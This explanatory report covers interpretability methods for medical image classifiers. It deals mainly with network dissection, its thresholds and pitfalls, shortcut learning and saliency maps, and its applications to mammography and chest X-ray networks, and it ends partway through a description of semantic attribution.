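# Network dissection, disentangled representations and self-explaining networks in medical deep learning

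## What an explanation of a medical image model has to do

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray or a mammogram, and returns a probability for one or more diseases. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings (parameters) come from training on labelled images. Anyone with the file can read the network's millions of parameters, but a radiologist can't tell from them why one patient got a probability of 0.9 and the next 0.1.

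Three lines of research try to explain a model's output in terms a doctor would use. Network dissection names the internal parts of a trained network. In work on disentangled representations, researchers train a network so that each internal variable represents one factor of the image, such as the size of the heart. Self-explaining networks write a sentence justifying the diagnosis along with the diagnosis itself.

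### From X-ray to probability

Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues introduced a pneumonia detector in *CheXNet* (2017). The detector, also called CheXNet, is a 121-layer convolutional network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays whose labels were extracted by software from radiologists' reports. *Convolutional neural networks* (2018), by Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, explains the basic operations of such networks to radiologists.

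The software first shrinks the X-ray to a grid of 224 × 224 brightness values. The first layer of the network holds a set of filters, which are small grids of numbers, often 3 × 3. The network places each filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each number by the pixel value beneath it, adds the products and stores the sum, then repeats this at every other position. The sums form a new grid called the activation map. A filter with positive numbers on its left side and negative numbers on its right gives sums far from zero along vertical edges and near zero over uniform areas. The network then sets every negative sum to zero. The remaining values show where in the image the filter responds, and how strongly. Each such filter is called a unit or, in many papers, a neuron.

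Filters in later layers work on the activation maps of earlier layers instead of on pixels, so they can respond to combinations such as edges that form a rib, or a texture inside a curved outline. The network also shrinks the maps between some layers, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet for *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018). Their network had 6,963,081 parameters, and its final activation maps were only 7 × 7 cells.

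The last step is short. The network averages each final activation map f_k to a single number, multiplies that number by a weight w_k, and adds up the results together with a constant b:

S = b + Σ_k w_k · average(f_k)

The sigmoid function turns the score S into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−S)). A score of 0 gives 0.5 and a score of 2 gives about 0.88.

Training sets the filters and the weights. For each batch of images, an algorithm computes a loss L, which measures how far the probabilities are from the labels. It then moves every parameter w a small step, scaled by α, in the direction that lowers L: w ← w − α · ∂L/∂w. This rule doesn't specify which patterns in the pixels to use, so any pattern that predicts the label will lower the loss, whether or not a doctor would accept it as a sign of disease.

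### Transformers and models that write

Many newer systems replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, much as a language model does with words. An image of 224 × 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. Each layer then updates every patch's list with information from all the other patches, a step called self-attention. Self-attention can combine information from opposite corners of the image in the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood at a time. There are no image filters after the patches are cut, but one coordinate of a layer's output can still be treated as a unit, because its values form an activation map when arranged by patch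 position.

A vision-language model joins an image network of this kind to a language model. The system in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025) turns a 512 × 512 X-ray into 1,024 lists of 384 numbers, then expands each list to 768 numbers, the length its language model, GPT-2, uses to represent a word. GPT-2 writes the report from these lists. Google's MedGemma uses an image network with 400 million parameters, according to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), and this network turns an 896 × 896 image into 256 word-like tokens, according to *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025). Because these models write fluent sentences about an image, readers may be tempted to treat the sentences as reasons.

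### What a good score leaves open

The usual score for a classifier is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of diseased patients the classifier correctly flags against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, as the threshold for flagging is lowered. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

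Zech and colleagues showed that a high AUC can be weak evidence that a network has learned to recognize disease. They trained a pneumonia network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%), so the researchers tried ranking images by hospital alone. This gave an AUC of 0.861, because more than nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about eight in ten of the others came from the NIH.

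A network can easily learn to recognize which hospital an X-ray came from. When Zech and colleagues trained one to identify the source of an image, it was right for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays. One strong cue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view to mark left or right. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease, is called a shortcut.

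To test whether the pneumonia network would use the source hospital as a cue, the team drew training sets with the same overall pneumonia rate and varied only the share of cases from each of the two hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was 0.739 on images from the training hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the second gap is much too large to be explained by the small sample.

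Vision-language models can also be right without using the image, because the question alone can reveal the answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions, swapping the X-rays while keeping the questions fixed. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered yes to every question. A language model that received no image scored 91.8% on a block of questions where the finding was always present. Four systems did use the image, but when the new X-ray had the opposite label, they still repeated about half of their originally correct answers, which were now wrong.

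### Where, and what was there

Radiologists most often meet explanations in the form of a saliency map, a heat map laid over the image to mark the regions that most influenced the prediction. There are several ways to compute one. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the probability moves. Gradient methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. CheXNet comes with a third type, the class activation map, which uses the last layer directly:

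M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k · f_k(x, y)

Here f_k(x, y) is the activation of unit k in one cell of the 7 × 7 grid. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) explain in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* that this works because weighting and adding over the grid can be done in either order. The average of M over the 49 cells, plus the constant b, is therefore exactly the score S, so the map shows how much each location contributes to the score.

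The formula also shows that each cell holds only the sum over all the units, so the individual contributions are lost. Suppose one unit responds to the edge of a collapsed lung and another to plastic tubing. A cell where the lung unit contributes 4 and the tubing unit 0 gets the same colour as a cell where the lung unit contributes 0 and the tubing unit 4.

One of the published CheXNet heat maps belongs to a patient with a pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse) and a chest tube to treat it. In the caption, the radiologist credits the network with detecting the abnormal lung, but a warm patch over that side of the chest is equally consistent with a response to the tube. Zech and colleagues point out that chest tubes are frequent in the NIH's pneumothorax images, and that a network that had learned to detect tubes could miss untreated patients in an emergency department.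 Salahuddin, Woodruff and colleagues (2021), in *Transparency of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Analysis*, list this as a general limit of such maps, which mark the relevant regions but don't show how those regions contribute.

A heat map doesn't reliably expose a shortcut either. In the network that identified hospitals, an average of 36 of the 49 cells were each enough to identify an NIH image with at least 95% certainty. Traces of the hospital were spread across the image, including the lungs, so a heat map centred on the lungs doesn't rule out a shortcut.

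Some heat maps also fail to show where the relevant evidence is. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Aktas, Durak and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which several popular methods gave similar maps even after the experimenters replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones. Those maps mostly traced edges and textures in the image. On mammograms, the hottest point of three common kinds of map fell inside the expert-outlined lesion in only 30% to 41% of cases.

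### Plausible, faithful, useful

Suppose a pneumonia model prints "lung opacity" under an X-ray, meaning a whitish area where fluid or tissue has replaced air. The explanation is plausible, because the patient does have an opacity and a radiologist would find the sentence sensible. But the model's predicted probability came from the hospital's metal token in the image. It drops when the token is erased and doesn't change when the opacity is erased. The explanation is therefore not faithful, because it doesn't report what the output depended on. "Metal token, upper corner" would have been faithful, but a clinician would have found it absurd. Aktas and colleagues consider the plausible but unfaithful explanation the more worrying of the two, because nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking at it.

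So there are three separate questions to ask of an explanation, and each needs its own kind of test.

- Is it true of the model? Someone has to change the image or the network and check that the output moves as the explanation implies.
- Is it medically correct? This takes a comparison with what is really in the patient, usually through an expert's reading.
- Does it improve the clinician's decision? Only a trial with clinicians can answer that.

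"Lung opacity" passes the second test but fails the first. If a network responds to a harmless nipple shadow and reports a lung nodule, the report passes the first test because it describes the network's output accurately enough, but it fails the second because it is wrong about the patient. An explanation can pass both and still fail the third, either because the radiologist had already seen the finding or because good explanations on easy cases encourage over-reliance, which means following the model when it is wrong. Researchers have rarely run these tests. Aktas and colleagues cite a review of 490 radiology studies of deep learning published between 2016 and early 2021, of which 179 included explanations and one formally measured their quality.

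Which question matters most depends on who is asking. A developer looking for shortcuts in the model needs an explanation that is true to the model, even if it sounds odd. An auditor, such as a hospital physicist or a regulator deciding whether a product is fit for use, needs the same, but more for the model's general behaviour (a global explanation, in the terms Salahuddin and colleagues use) than for any single image. A clinician wants a local explanation, about one patient's X-ray, that is correct and changes what to do next. Patients will probably get their explanations through the clinician. The European Union's AI Act gives individuals a right to an explanation of certain automated decisions, but Aktas and colleagues note that this right doesn't extend to medical devices.

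### Three routes

This report takes its grouping of methods from *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018). The paper separates explanations of a network's processing, which cover why an input led to an output, from explanations of its representation, which cover what information the network contains. Saliency maps belong to the first group and network dissection to the second. A third group, explanation-producing systems, covers networks designed from the start to be easier to explain, and the paper places both disentangled representations and generated sentences there. Disentangled representations fit a little awkwardly, since they could also belong to the second group, though training has already organized them. Still, the distinction between explaining an existing network and building a different one is useful.

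Medicine was slow to adopt the second kind. Luo, Tseng and colleagues (2019), in *Balancing accuracy and interpretability of machine learning approaches*, borrowed Gilpin's definitions for radiation oncology and wrote that nobody had yet used disentangled layers to predict radiotherapy outcomes. Five years later, Munroe and colleagues listed eight papers with disentangled codes among the 75 brain-imaging studies they reviewed.

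Network dissection leaves the network unchanged but needs images in which someone has outlined the concepts of interest. A concept is anything a person can name and recognise, such as a calcification. Software then measures how well each unit's active regions overlap with the outlines. Disentangling requires training a new model, and the factors it separates may not be ones a radiologist would recognise. Written explanations usually require many human-written examples for training. They are also likely to have the widest gap between plausibility and faithfulness, because a network trained to imitate what radiologists write will sound like a radiologist whatever its diagnosis depended on.

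## How to dissect a network, step by step

If a unit in a network detects lamps, it should respond most strongly to the parts of an image that show lamps. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this test into a procedure that software can run on every unit. They developed it on networks that classify everyday photographs, and the same steps apply to medical images once somebody has outlined the medical concepts in them.

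### The procedure

The images for dissection come from a probing dataset, in which annotators have marked where each concept appears. Bau and colleagues built one named Broden, short for "Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset", by merging five existing collections. It covers 1,197 concepts in six categories: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For most concepts the annotation is a mask, a grid with a 1 at every pixel that belongs to the concept and a 0 elsewhere. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image, and software gives each pixel one of eleven colour names. Labels can overlap, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as cat, leg and black. Some categories have many more examples per concept than others, with an average of 491 images for each object and 38 for each scene.

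With the images ready, dissection takes six steps.

1. Run every image x through the network and record the activation map A_k(x) of each unit k.
2. Pool all the values of unit k, over every image and every position, and find the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of them exceed: P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the concept masks, using bilinear interpolation (a weighted average of neighbouring values) to fill the gaps. The result is S_k(x).
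4. Turn S_k(x) into a mask M_k(x), with a 1 wherever S_k(x) ≥ T_k and a 0 elsewhere.
5. For each concept c, with mask L_c(x), count the pixels that the two masks share and the pixels that at least one of them covers. Add up each count over the images and divide:

   IoU_k,c = Σ_x |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ_x |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a concept detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

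Step 2 sets a separate threshold for each unit because units work on different scales, so a value of 5 may be high for one and ordinary for another. Keeping only the top 0.5% of a unit's values leaves an average of about one cell per image on a 14 × 14 grid, and about one cell for every four images on CheXNet's 7 × 7 grid.

The sums in step 5 include only images that have at least one label from the concept's own category. Otherwise, a unit that detects cars would get a lower score for responding to a car in a texture photograph where nobody had labelled the objects.

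Suppose there are three such images and the concept is "car". In the first, the unit's mask and the car mask share 30 pixels and together cover 200. In the second, they share 12 and cover 150. In the third, they share none and cover 100, perhaps because the unit responded to a bus. The score is (30 + 12 + 0) / (200 + 150 + 100) = 42/450 = 0.093, so the unit counts as a car detector. Averaging the three ratios would give 0.077. The dataset-wide score gives more weight to images with large regions.

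Bau and colleagues summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that at least one unit in the layer detects. Five units that all detect cars therefore add one to the count.

### Why 0.04 is enough for a match

An IoU of 0.093 looks like a poor match, and the threshold of 0.04 is even lower. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) calls this threshold "surprisingly low" and criticizes Bau and colleagues for not justifying it. Even the best units they display reach only about 0.30.

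Part of the answer is arithmetic. Let a be the share of the counted pixels where the unit is active, and c the share that the concept covers. The best possible case is that the smaller region lies wholly inside the larger one, so

maximum IoU = min(a, c) / max(a, c)

If a unit is active on 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 10%, the IoU can't exceed 0.005/0.10 = 0.05, so even a unit that never responded outside the concept would only just pass the 0.04 threshold. A concept that covered more than 12.5% of the pixels couldn't have a detector. These limits are approximate, because step 2 fixes the 0.5% over the whole probing dataset, and the share may be somewhat higher or lower in the images that count for one category. If the unit's active pixels fell at random, its expected IoU with the 10% concept would be about 0.005, so 0.04 is roughly eight times the chance level.

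The same threshold is much more lenient for small concepts. If the concept also covers 0.5% of the pixels, the highest possible IoU is 1, and a unit passes 0.04 when 8% of its active region falls on the concept. A threshold above 0.04 is probably better for small concepts such as calcifications.

A unit with a low IoU can still recognize its concept well. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) dissected VGG-16, a network trained to classify scenes, and found a unit that matched airplanes with an IoU of 0.09, although "airplane" was never a training label. The researchers then used that unit alone to separate airplane photographs from others in a different collection, by checking whether its highest activation passed a fixed value. Its balanced accuracy was 85.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Outlining objects exactly is hard even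 for systems built to do it. The segmentation network that supplied the masks in this study had a mean IoU of 0.234 on objects.

This supports the low threshold for one well-chosen unit, but most units match their concepts less closely. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, ran network dissection on five networks and found average IoUs between 0.03 and 0.05. Even the best available label for a typical unit therefore scores close to the threshold.

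### Whether people agree with the names

Bau and colleagues checked the names against human judgement on AlexNet, an early network with five convolutional layers (conv1 to conv5), trained to classify scenes. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw 15 images for each unit, with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and said whether a phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people who had looked at the same unit earlier.

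| Layer | Units with an agreed human description | Human labels judged descriptive | Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The 71% at conv5 is fairly good for an automatic method, but it leaves out the 62 units for which people had no agreed description, so it isn't a success rate for the whole layer. The raters also saw only each unit's strongest responses, so the check doesn't cover the weaker ones.

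Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same work, report results by type of concept. At conv5, raters accepted 86% of the method's scene labels and 75% of its object labels, but only 39% of its texture labels. They accepted 96% of the human labels for those texture units, so the patterns were recognisable and the method's labels were often wrong. There were only 23 such units, but the gap is a bad sign for medical images, where texture is often the finding. Other mismatches are less serious, such as a conv4 unit that the method labelled "crosswalk" and a person labelled "horizontal lines".

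### Rotating the units

Even if raters agree with the labels, single units may not be the right thing to name. A layer with 256 units outputs 256 numbers at each position, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. Any other set of perpendicular axes would describe the same point equally well. Earlier researchers had reported that random mixtures of units were just as easy to interpret as the units themselves. If so, we would learn little from a unit's name about how the network had organised its information.

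Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the axes. With two units, u for lamps and v for dogs, a rotation by 45 degrees replaces their values with (u + v)/√2 and (v − u)/√2. The first new value rises for lamps and for dogs, so neither name fits it well, yet nothing has been lost, because u and v can be calculated back from the new pair. The experiment did the same with all 256 units of conv5, using a random rotation matrix Q. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, the rotated output is Qf(x), and a network that first applies the reverse rotation Qᵀ gives exactly the original answer:

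g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

The accuracy is therefore identical, but the number of unique detectors fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew as the rotation increased.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one for scenes and one for objects, and the count dropped in both. They also checked that a network could learn from the rotated values without being given the reverse rotation. After they retrained the later layers, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

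The result shows that units in these networks match nameable concepts far better than random directions do, so naming them isn't arbitrary. It also shows that a network can be just as accurate when hardly any of its units match such a concept, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee that dissection will find any that do.

The result doesn't show that each unit stands for one concept. A unit can beat a random mixture and still be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. La Rosa and colleagues cite an earlier count in which 31% of units were polysemantic even at their highest activations. The result also doesn't show that single units are the best directions to name, because they were compared with random mixtures, and a carefully chosen mixture might match a concept better. Finally, it can't show that the network uses a unit for the purpose its name suggests, because that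 requires experiments that switch the unit off.

The result also covers only some networks. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) traces the special status of single units to ReLU, which sets every negative value to zero. ReLU acts on each unit separately. A matching change after ReLU can undo swapping two units or doubling one before it, but no change after ReLU can undo a general rotation. On this account, ReLU ties the network's information to the unit axes, and the axes should lose their special status without it.

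Their experiments mostly support this. In an ordinary ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, rotation reduced the number of interpretable units, as before. They then trained a version without the ReLU at the end of each block of layers, and rotation no longer reduced the number. In ConvNeXt, a newer design that also lacks this final ReLU, rotation increased it. Before rotation, both of these networks had far fewer interpretable units than the ordinary ResNet-50. They didn't test vision transformers, but the layer outputs of those networks don't pass through a ReLU either, so it would be sensible to run the rotation test on one before trusting names for its individual coordinates.

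### What training changes

The design of a network affects how many detectors it has. When Zhou and colleagues compared the last convolutional layers of five designs, ResNet had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They conclude that deeper networks seem more interpretable. But the layers also differ in width, and when they divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG came first. Widening AlexNet's conv5 from 256 to 768 units, along with some changes to later layers, produced many more unique detectors at nearly the same accuracy, but going on to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few.

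The training task also affects a network's detectors. Networks trained to classify scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to classify objects, probably because recognising a kitchen involves recognising an oven and a table. Bau and colleagues also dissected self-supervised networks, which learn from a task that needs no human labels, such as putting the pieces of an image back in order. These had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One network, trained to add colour to black-and-white photographs, had almost no colour detectors because it had never received colour as input.

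Two common training techniques changed the results without changing accuracy much. Dropout switches off a random selection of units at each training step. AlexNet trained without it had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 49.2%. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread within each training batch. Adding it raised accuracy to 50.5% but sharply reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for the axes to rotate during training, with much the same effect as their deliberate rotation. Batch normalisation doesn't always prevent detectors from forming, though, because ResNet uses it throughout and still ranked first among the five designs.

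Names can also go out of date after fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned network needs a new dissection. Developers often fine-tune a network that already classifies photographs by continuing to train it on a new task. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an object classifier to recognise scenes, 139 of its 256 conv5 units kept their concept and the other 117 changed. One unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls.

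### Choices that change the names

Dissecting a network requires choosing a layer, a quantile (the 0.5% in step 2), an IoU threshold and a list of concepts. None of these choices has a single correct answer, and a different choice can give the same unit a different name.

Researchers usually dissect the last convolutional layer. In AlexNet, the first two layers contain mostly colour and texture detectors, while object and part detectors appear mainly in conv5. Earlier layers can be better for finding small things such as object parts. In VGG-16, Bau and colleagues found in 2020 that units in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, while units two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part.

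The quantile determines how much of a unit's behaviour the name describes. Zhou and colleagues found fewer object detectors when they used less than 0.5% of the activations, and vaguer names when they used more. For example, a unit selective for paintings and another selective for horses were both labelled "brown". La Rosa and colleagues saw the same shift from objects to colours. To measure the effect of weaker activations, they sorted activations into five bands by strength and set one band at a time to zero. This changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of the network's predictions, depending on the band, while removing only the top 0.5% changed 12.9%. The weaker activations therefore affect the output, but standard dissection ignores them. Including them doesn't solve the problem, because the weakest band mostly received labels such as "black or blue or grey", which untrained networks also produce.

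Changing the IoU threshold changes how many units count as detectors, but Bau and colleagues report that the ranking of networks stays the same. So a threshold of 0.04 is reasonable for comparing networks, but passing it is much weaker evidence about any one unit. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* (2022) uses a higher threshold of 0.2 for the overlap with a region the user has marked, and the user then looks at the unit's top images before naming it.

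The list of concepts probably matters most. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) dissected one scene classifier twice, using two parts of Broden, ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 units that passed the IoU threshold of 0.04 both times, about half had very different names (60 in the main text, 69 in the appendix). One unit was a "pool table" detector with ADE20k (IoU 0.069) and a "horse" detector with Pascal (IoU 0.171).

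Only 7 of the 69 units passed 0.04 for both of their names, so polysemantic units explain only a small part of this. The images in the two datasets also differ a lot. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, and Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with images that resemble its training images.

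Network dissection can't name a unit after a concept that isn't on its list, however well the unit detects that concept. Zhou and colleagues give "the corner of a room" as an example. The method will still return the best match among the listed concepts, which may be wrong or too general. A very specific unit, such as one that responds only to the legs of wooden stools, would score poorly on "chair" and might not count as a detector. The method would also miss a concept that several units represent jointly, because it scores one unit at a time.

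Later methods try to make the concept list less restrictive. Some build names from logical combinations of concepts, such as "(cat or car) and white", and keep the combination with the highest IoU. La Rosa and colleagues found that combinations of three concepts raised the average IoU in one network from 0.05 to 0.08, but they warn that longer formulas can raise the score artificially. There are far too many combinations to try them all, so these methods usually extend only the best few candidates at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this search may miss the best combination.

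Other methods reduce the need for hand-drawn masks. Bau and colleagues (2020) used a segmentation network to outline 1,825 concepts automatically. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) describes newer systems that describe a unit in free text with a captioning model, or use CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image. These systems can produce names that no annotator had thought to list, but they still depend on matching a unit's responses to words. The 2026 paper argues that such a match can't establish whether the unit encodes the concept.

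## Naming the units of medical networks

Network dissection needs labelled concepts, and medicine has few of them. The Broden dataset covers 1,197 everyday concepts, while the main dissection study of chest X-ray networks had 14. Outlining a lesion takes a specialist, and many findings have no clear edge. Researchers have therefore tried three sources of names: experts who look at the images that activate a unit most strongly, the few existing segmentation masks, and vision-language models that match images with words.

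| Source of names | Main cost | What it can name | Common failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert readers | A specialist's time for every unit | Anything the specialist recognises | Most units stay unnamed; the name describes only the images on show |
| Masks | Outlines drawn in advance | Only the outlined concepts | The best match on a short list may be wrong |
| Vision-language models | Minutes or hours of computing | Any word or phrase on a list | The name may describe something else in the same images |

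### Expert readers

Wu, Peck and colleagues (2018), in *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification*, asked specialists what the units of mammography networks respond to. The team fine-tuned four photograph-classification networks on a public collection of 2,500 mammography studies. Full mammograms were too large for the networks, so the team split each one into overlapping patches a quarter of its width. The training labels indicated only whether a patch contained cancer. The four networks reached AUCs between 0.863 and 0.893.

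Three of the co-authors, two breast radiologists and a medical physicist, then acted as readers. For each unit, they saw the patches that activated it most, with the active region highlighted, and could open the whole mammogram for context. They said whether the patches showed a recognisable phenomenon and, if so, described it and how it related to breast cancer.

The researchers compared the readers' notes on 134 units with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), the standard vocabulary radiologists use for mammograms. BI-RADS has terms for masses and their edges, calcifications (small deposits of calcium), breast density, and architectural distortion, where the tissue is pulled out of its usual pattern. Many of the units matched one of these terms. One responded to masses with spiculated edges, which have spikes that reach into the surrounding tissue, and others to "innumerable"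 calcifications or to fatty breast texture. A unit that responded to the chest muscle matched no BI-RADS category. The networks had learned to detect many of the features that BI-RADS describes, even though their training labels didn't name them.

Other units had no clear connection with breast cancer, and some responded to a mixture of masses and calcifications. Wu and colleagues don't say how many units fell into each group or how often the readers agreed. They also chose some units because their top patches mostly showed cancer, so we can't estimate from this study what share of a network's units have medical names.

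Three readers can't inspect every unit of a large network, so it makes sense to start with the units that affect the diagnosis most. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMiner*, did this for a network that sorts patches into normal, benign and malignant. They defined the influence of unit k on class c, for an image x, as the unit's highest activation times its weight for that class:

influence = max(f_k(x)) · w_k,c

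For each of the three classes, DeepMiner took the twenty units that most often ranked as influential. These 60 units were 3% of the 2,048 in the last convolutional layer, but they filled 59% of the places among the top eight units for normal images, 70% for benign ones and 76% for malignant ones. A radiologist and a medical physicist looked at all 60, and 45 could be named by at least one of them. To explain a new mammogram, DeepMiner takes the eight most influential units and shows up to five that have names, each with its activation map.

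The influence formula is only an approximation because it uses a unit's highest activation, while the network's score, as with CheXNet, depends on the average. Suppose that, on a 7 × 7 grid, one unit has the value 10 in a single cell and 0 elsewhere, while another has the value 2 in every cell. With equal weights, the first unit's influence is five times the second's. But their averages are about 0.2 and 2, so the second unit adds about ten times as much to the score. The formula therefore overstates the contribution of units that respond to small things such as calcifications, though this may suit a radiologist.

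One published explanation is for a mammogram with a benign mass that the network misclassified as malignant. A heat map marks the spot that most supported this classification. The most influential unit is active in the same place and is named "calcified vessels", a harmless finding. The heat map alone would show a radiologist where the network's evidence for cancer was. The unit's name also indicates that this evidence may be benign, which is a good reason to doubt the classification.

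It's less clear why the network went wrong. Wu and colleagues suggest that it identified something benign and then misclassified it. But a unit that ranks first for "malignant" has a positive weight for that class, so its activity was associated with cancer during training. Calcified vessels may have been common in the malignant training patches, or the unit may also respond to malignant calcifications in patches the experts didn't see. The unit's name isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities, and it doesn't match the radiologist's finding, which was a mass.

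The network also made the opposite mistake, classifying a malignant calcification as benign. The fifth unit on the list, whose name included the words "very suspicious", was active just below the calcification. An attentive reader might have caught the error, but only by giving the fifth name more weight than the first four.

The team also compared the names with the radiologists' written reports, using a score that averages how similar the words in two texts are. The score was 0.627 for the most influential unit and 0.533 for the top eight. The drop suggests the ranking has some value, but the figures are hard to interpret without a baseline, such as the score against another patient's report. Most names and reports draw on the same small vocabulary, and measures of word similarity tend to rate opposites such as "benign" and "malignant" as similar.

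DeepMiner requires experts to finish labelling before anyone can use its explanations. *An Interactive Interpretability System for Breast Cancer Screening with Deep Learning* criticizes this requirement and has radiologists label units during ordinary screening instead. After marking a region of a mammogram, the radiologist can name the matching units as a group. For later mammograms, the software reports how strongly the units under each name respond and how closely their active regions match any region the radiologist has marked.

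This reduces the work of labelling, but each search starts from something the radiologist already considers important. Radiologists would probably never name a unit that responds to a marker in the corner of the image, because nobody would mark the corner. The developers acknowledge that they haven't evaluated the system extensively, including whether users find the model's decisions clearer.

### Masks for a few concepts

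When masks exist, dissecting another network takes only computing time. In *Towards Semantic Interpretation of Thoracic Disease and COVID-19 Diagnosis Models*, Khakzar, Musatian and colleagues (2021) used masks to compare many ways of training the same chest X-ray network, which would have been impractical with human readers. Their 14 concepts came from two public datasets, one with boxes around eight diseases and the other with outlines of disease signs, parts of the lungs and medical equipment.

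Khakzar and colleagues followed the procedure of Bau and colleagues, except that they calculated each concept's IoU only over images that contain the concept. A unit's score therefore doesn't drop if the unit also responds to images without it. Suppose 50 X-rays show consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) and 950 show other diseases. In each of the 50, a unit's mask and the consolidation box share 20 pixels and together cover 200. The IoU is 1,000/10,000 = 0.10, well above the threshold of 0.04. If the unit is also active on 100 pixels in each of the other 950 images, including those images lowers the IoU to 1,000/105,000, or about 0.01. Under the rule that Khakzar and colleagues used, this unit counts as a consolidation detector, though it may only detect bright areas.

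The comparisons between networks are more reliable than the names of individual units, because the same naming rule applies to every network. One comparison examined the effect of a weighted loss on CheXpert, a large collection of labelled chest X-rays in which far more patients lack any given disease than have it. The loss corrects for this imbalance by multiplying the penalty for errors on positive cases by the ratio of negative to positive cases. The weighting raised the number of concept detectors from 65 to 100. Detectors for consolidation tripled, and those for pneumonia also increased a lot.

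The AUC didn't improve. Khakzar and colleagues describe the extra detectors as a gain in interpretability without a loss of accuracy, which is fair. But the result also means that the number of detectors is a poor measure of how well a network diagnoses disease. The unweighted network may have held much the same information in mixtures of units, as the rotated networks of Bau and colleagues did.

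The training labels also mattered. A network trained only to separate healthy from unhealthy X-rays mostly had detectors for an enlarged heart and for the central part of the chest. Weighting added detectors for consolidation, pneumonia and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). Networks trained to score the severity of Covid-19 had more detectors when the labels gave a score for each of six lung regions than when they gave one score for the whole image. Training first on CheXpert also increased the number of detectors. As one of these networks trained, detectors for consolidation became more common and those for "left lung" became rarer. This is decent evidence that the detectors reflect the task, since severity depends on the first and not the second.

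#### Semantic attribution

The names so far describe a network in general. Khakzar and colleagues also used them to explain single predictions, with a method they call semantic attribution, which combines a unit's name with a measure of how much the unit contributed to one output.

1. Dissect the network, so that some units have names.
2. For one X-ray, calculate the contribution of each value a in each unit's activation map, using a method called integrated gradients:

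   s = a · ∫₀¹ (∂f(αa)/∂a) dα

Here f is the network's output, and the integral is the average slope of the output as the value rises from zero to its actual level. Adding up the absolute contributions |s| over all positions in the map gives one number for each unit. The method then selects the unit with the highest number, reports its name if it has one, and shows where in the image its contributions were largest.

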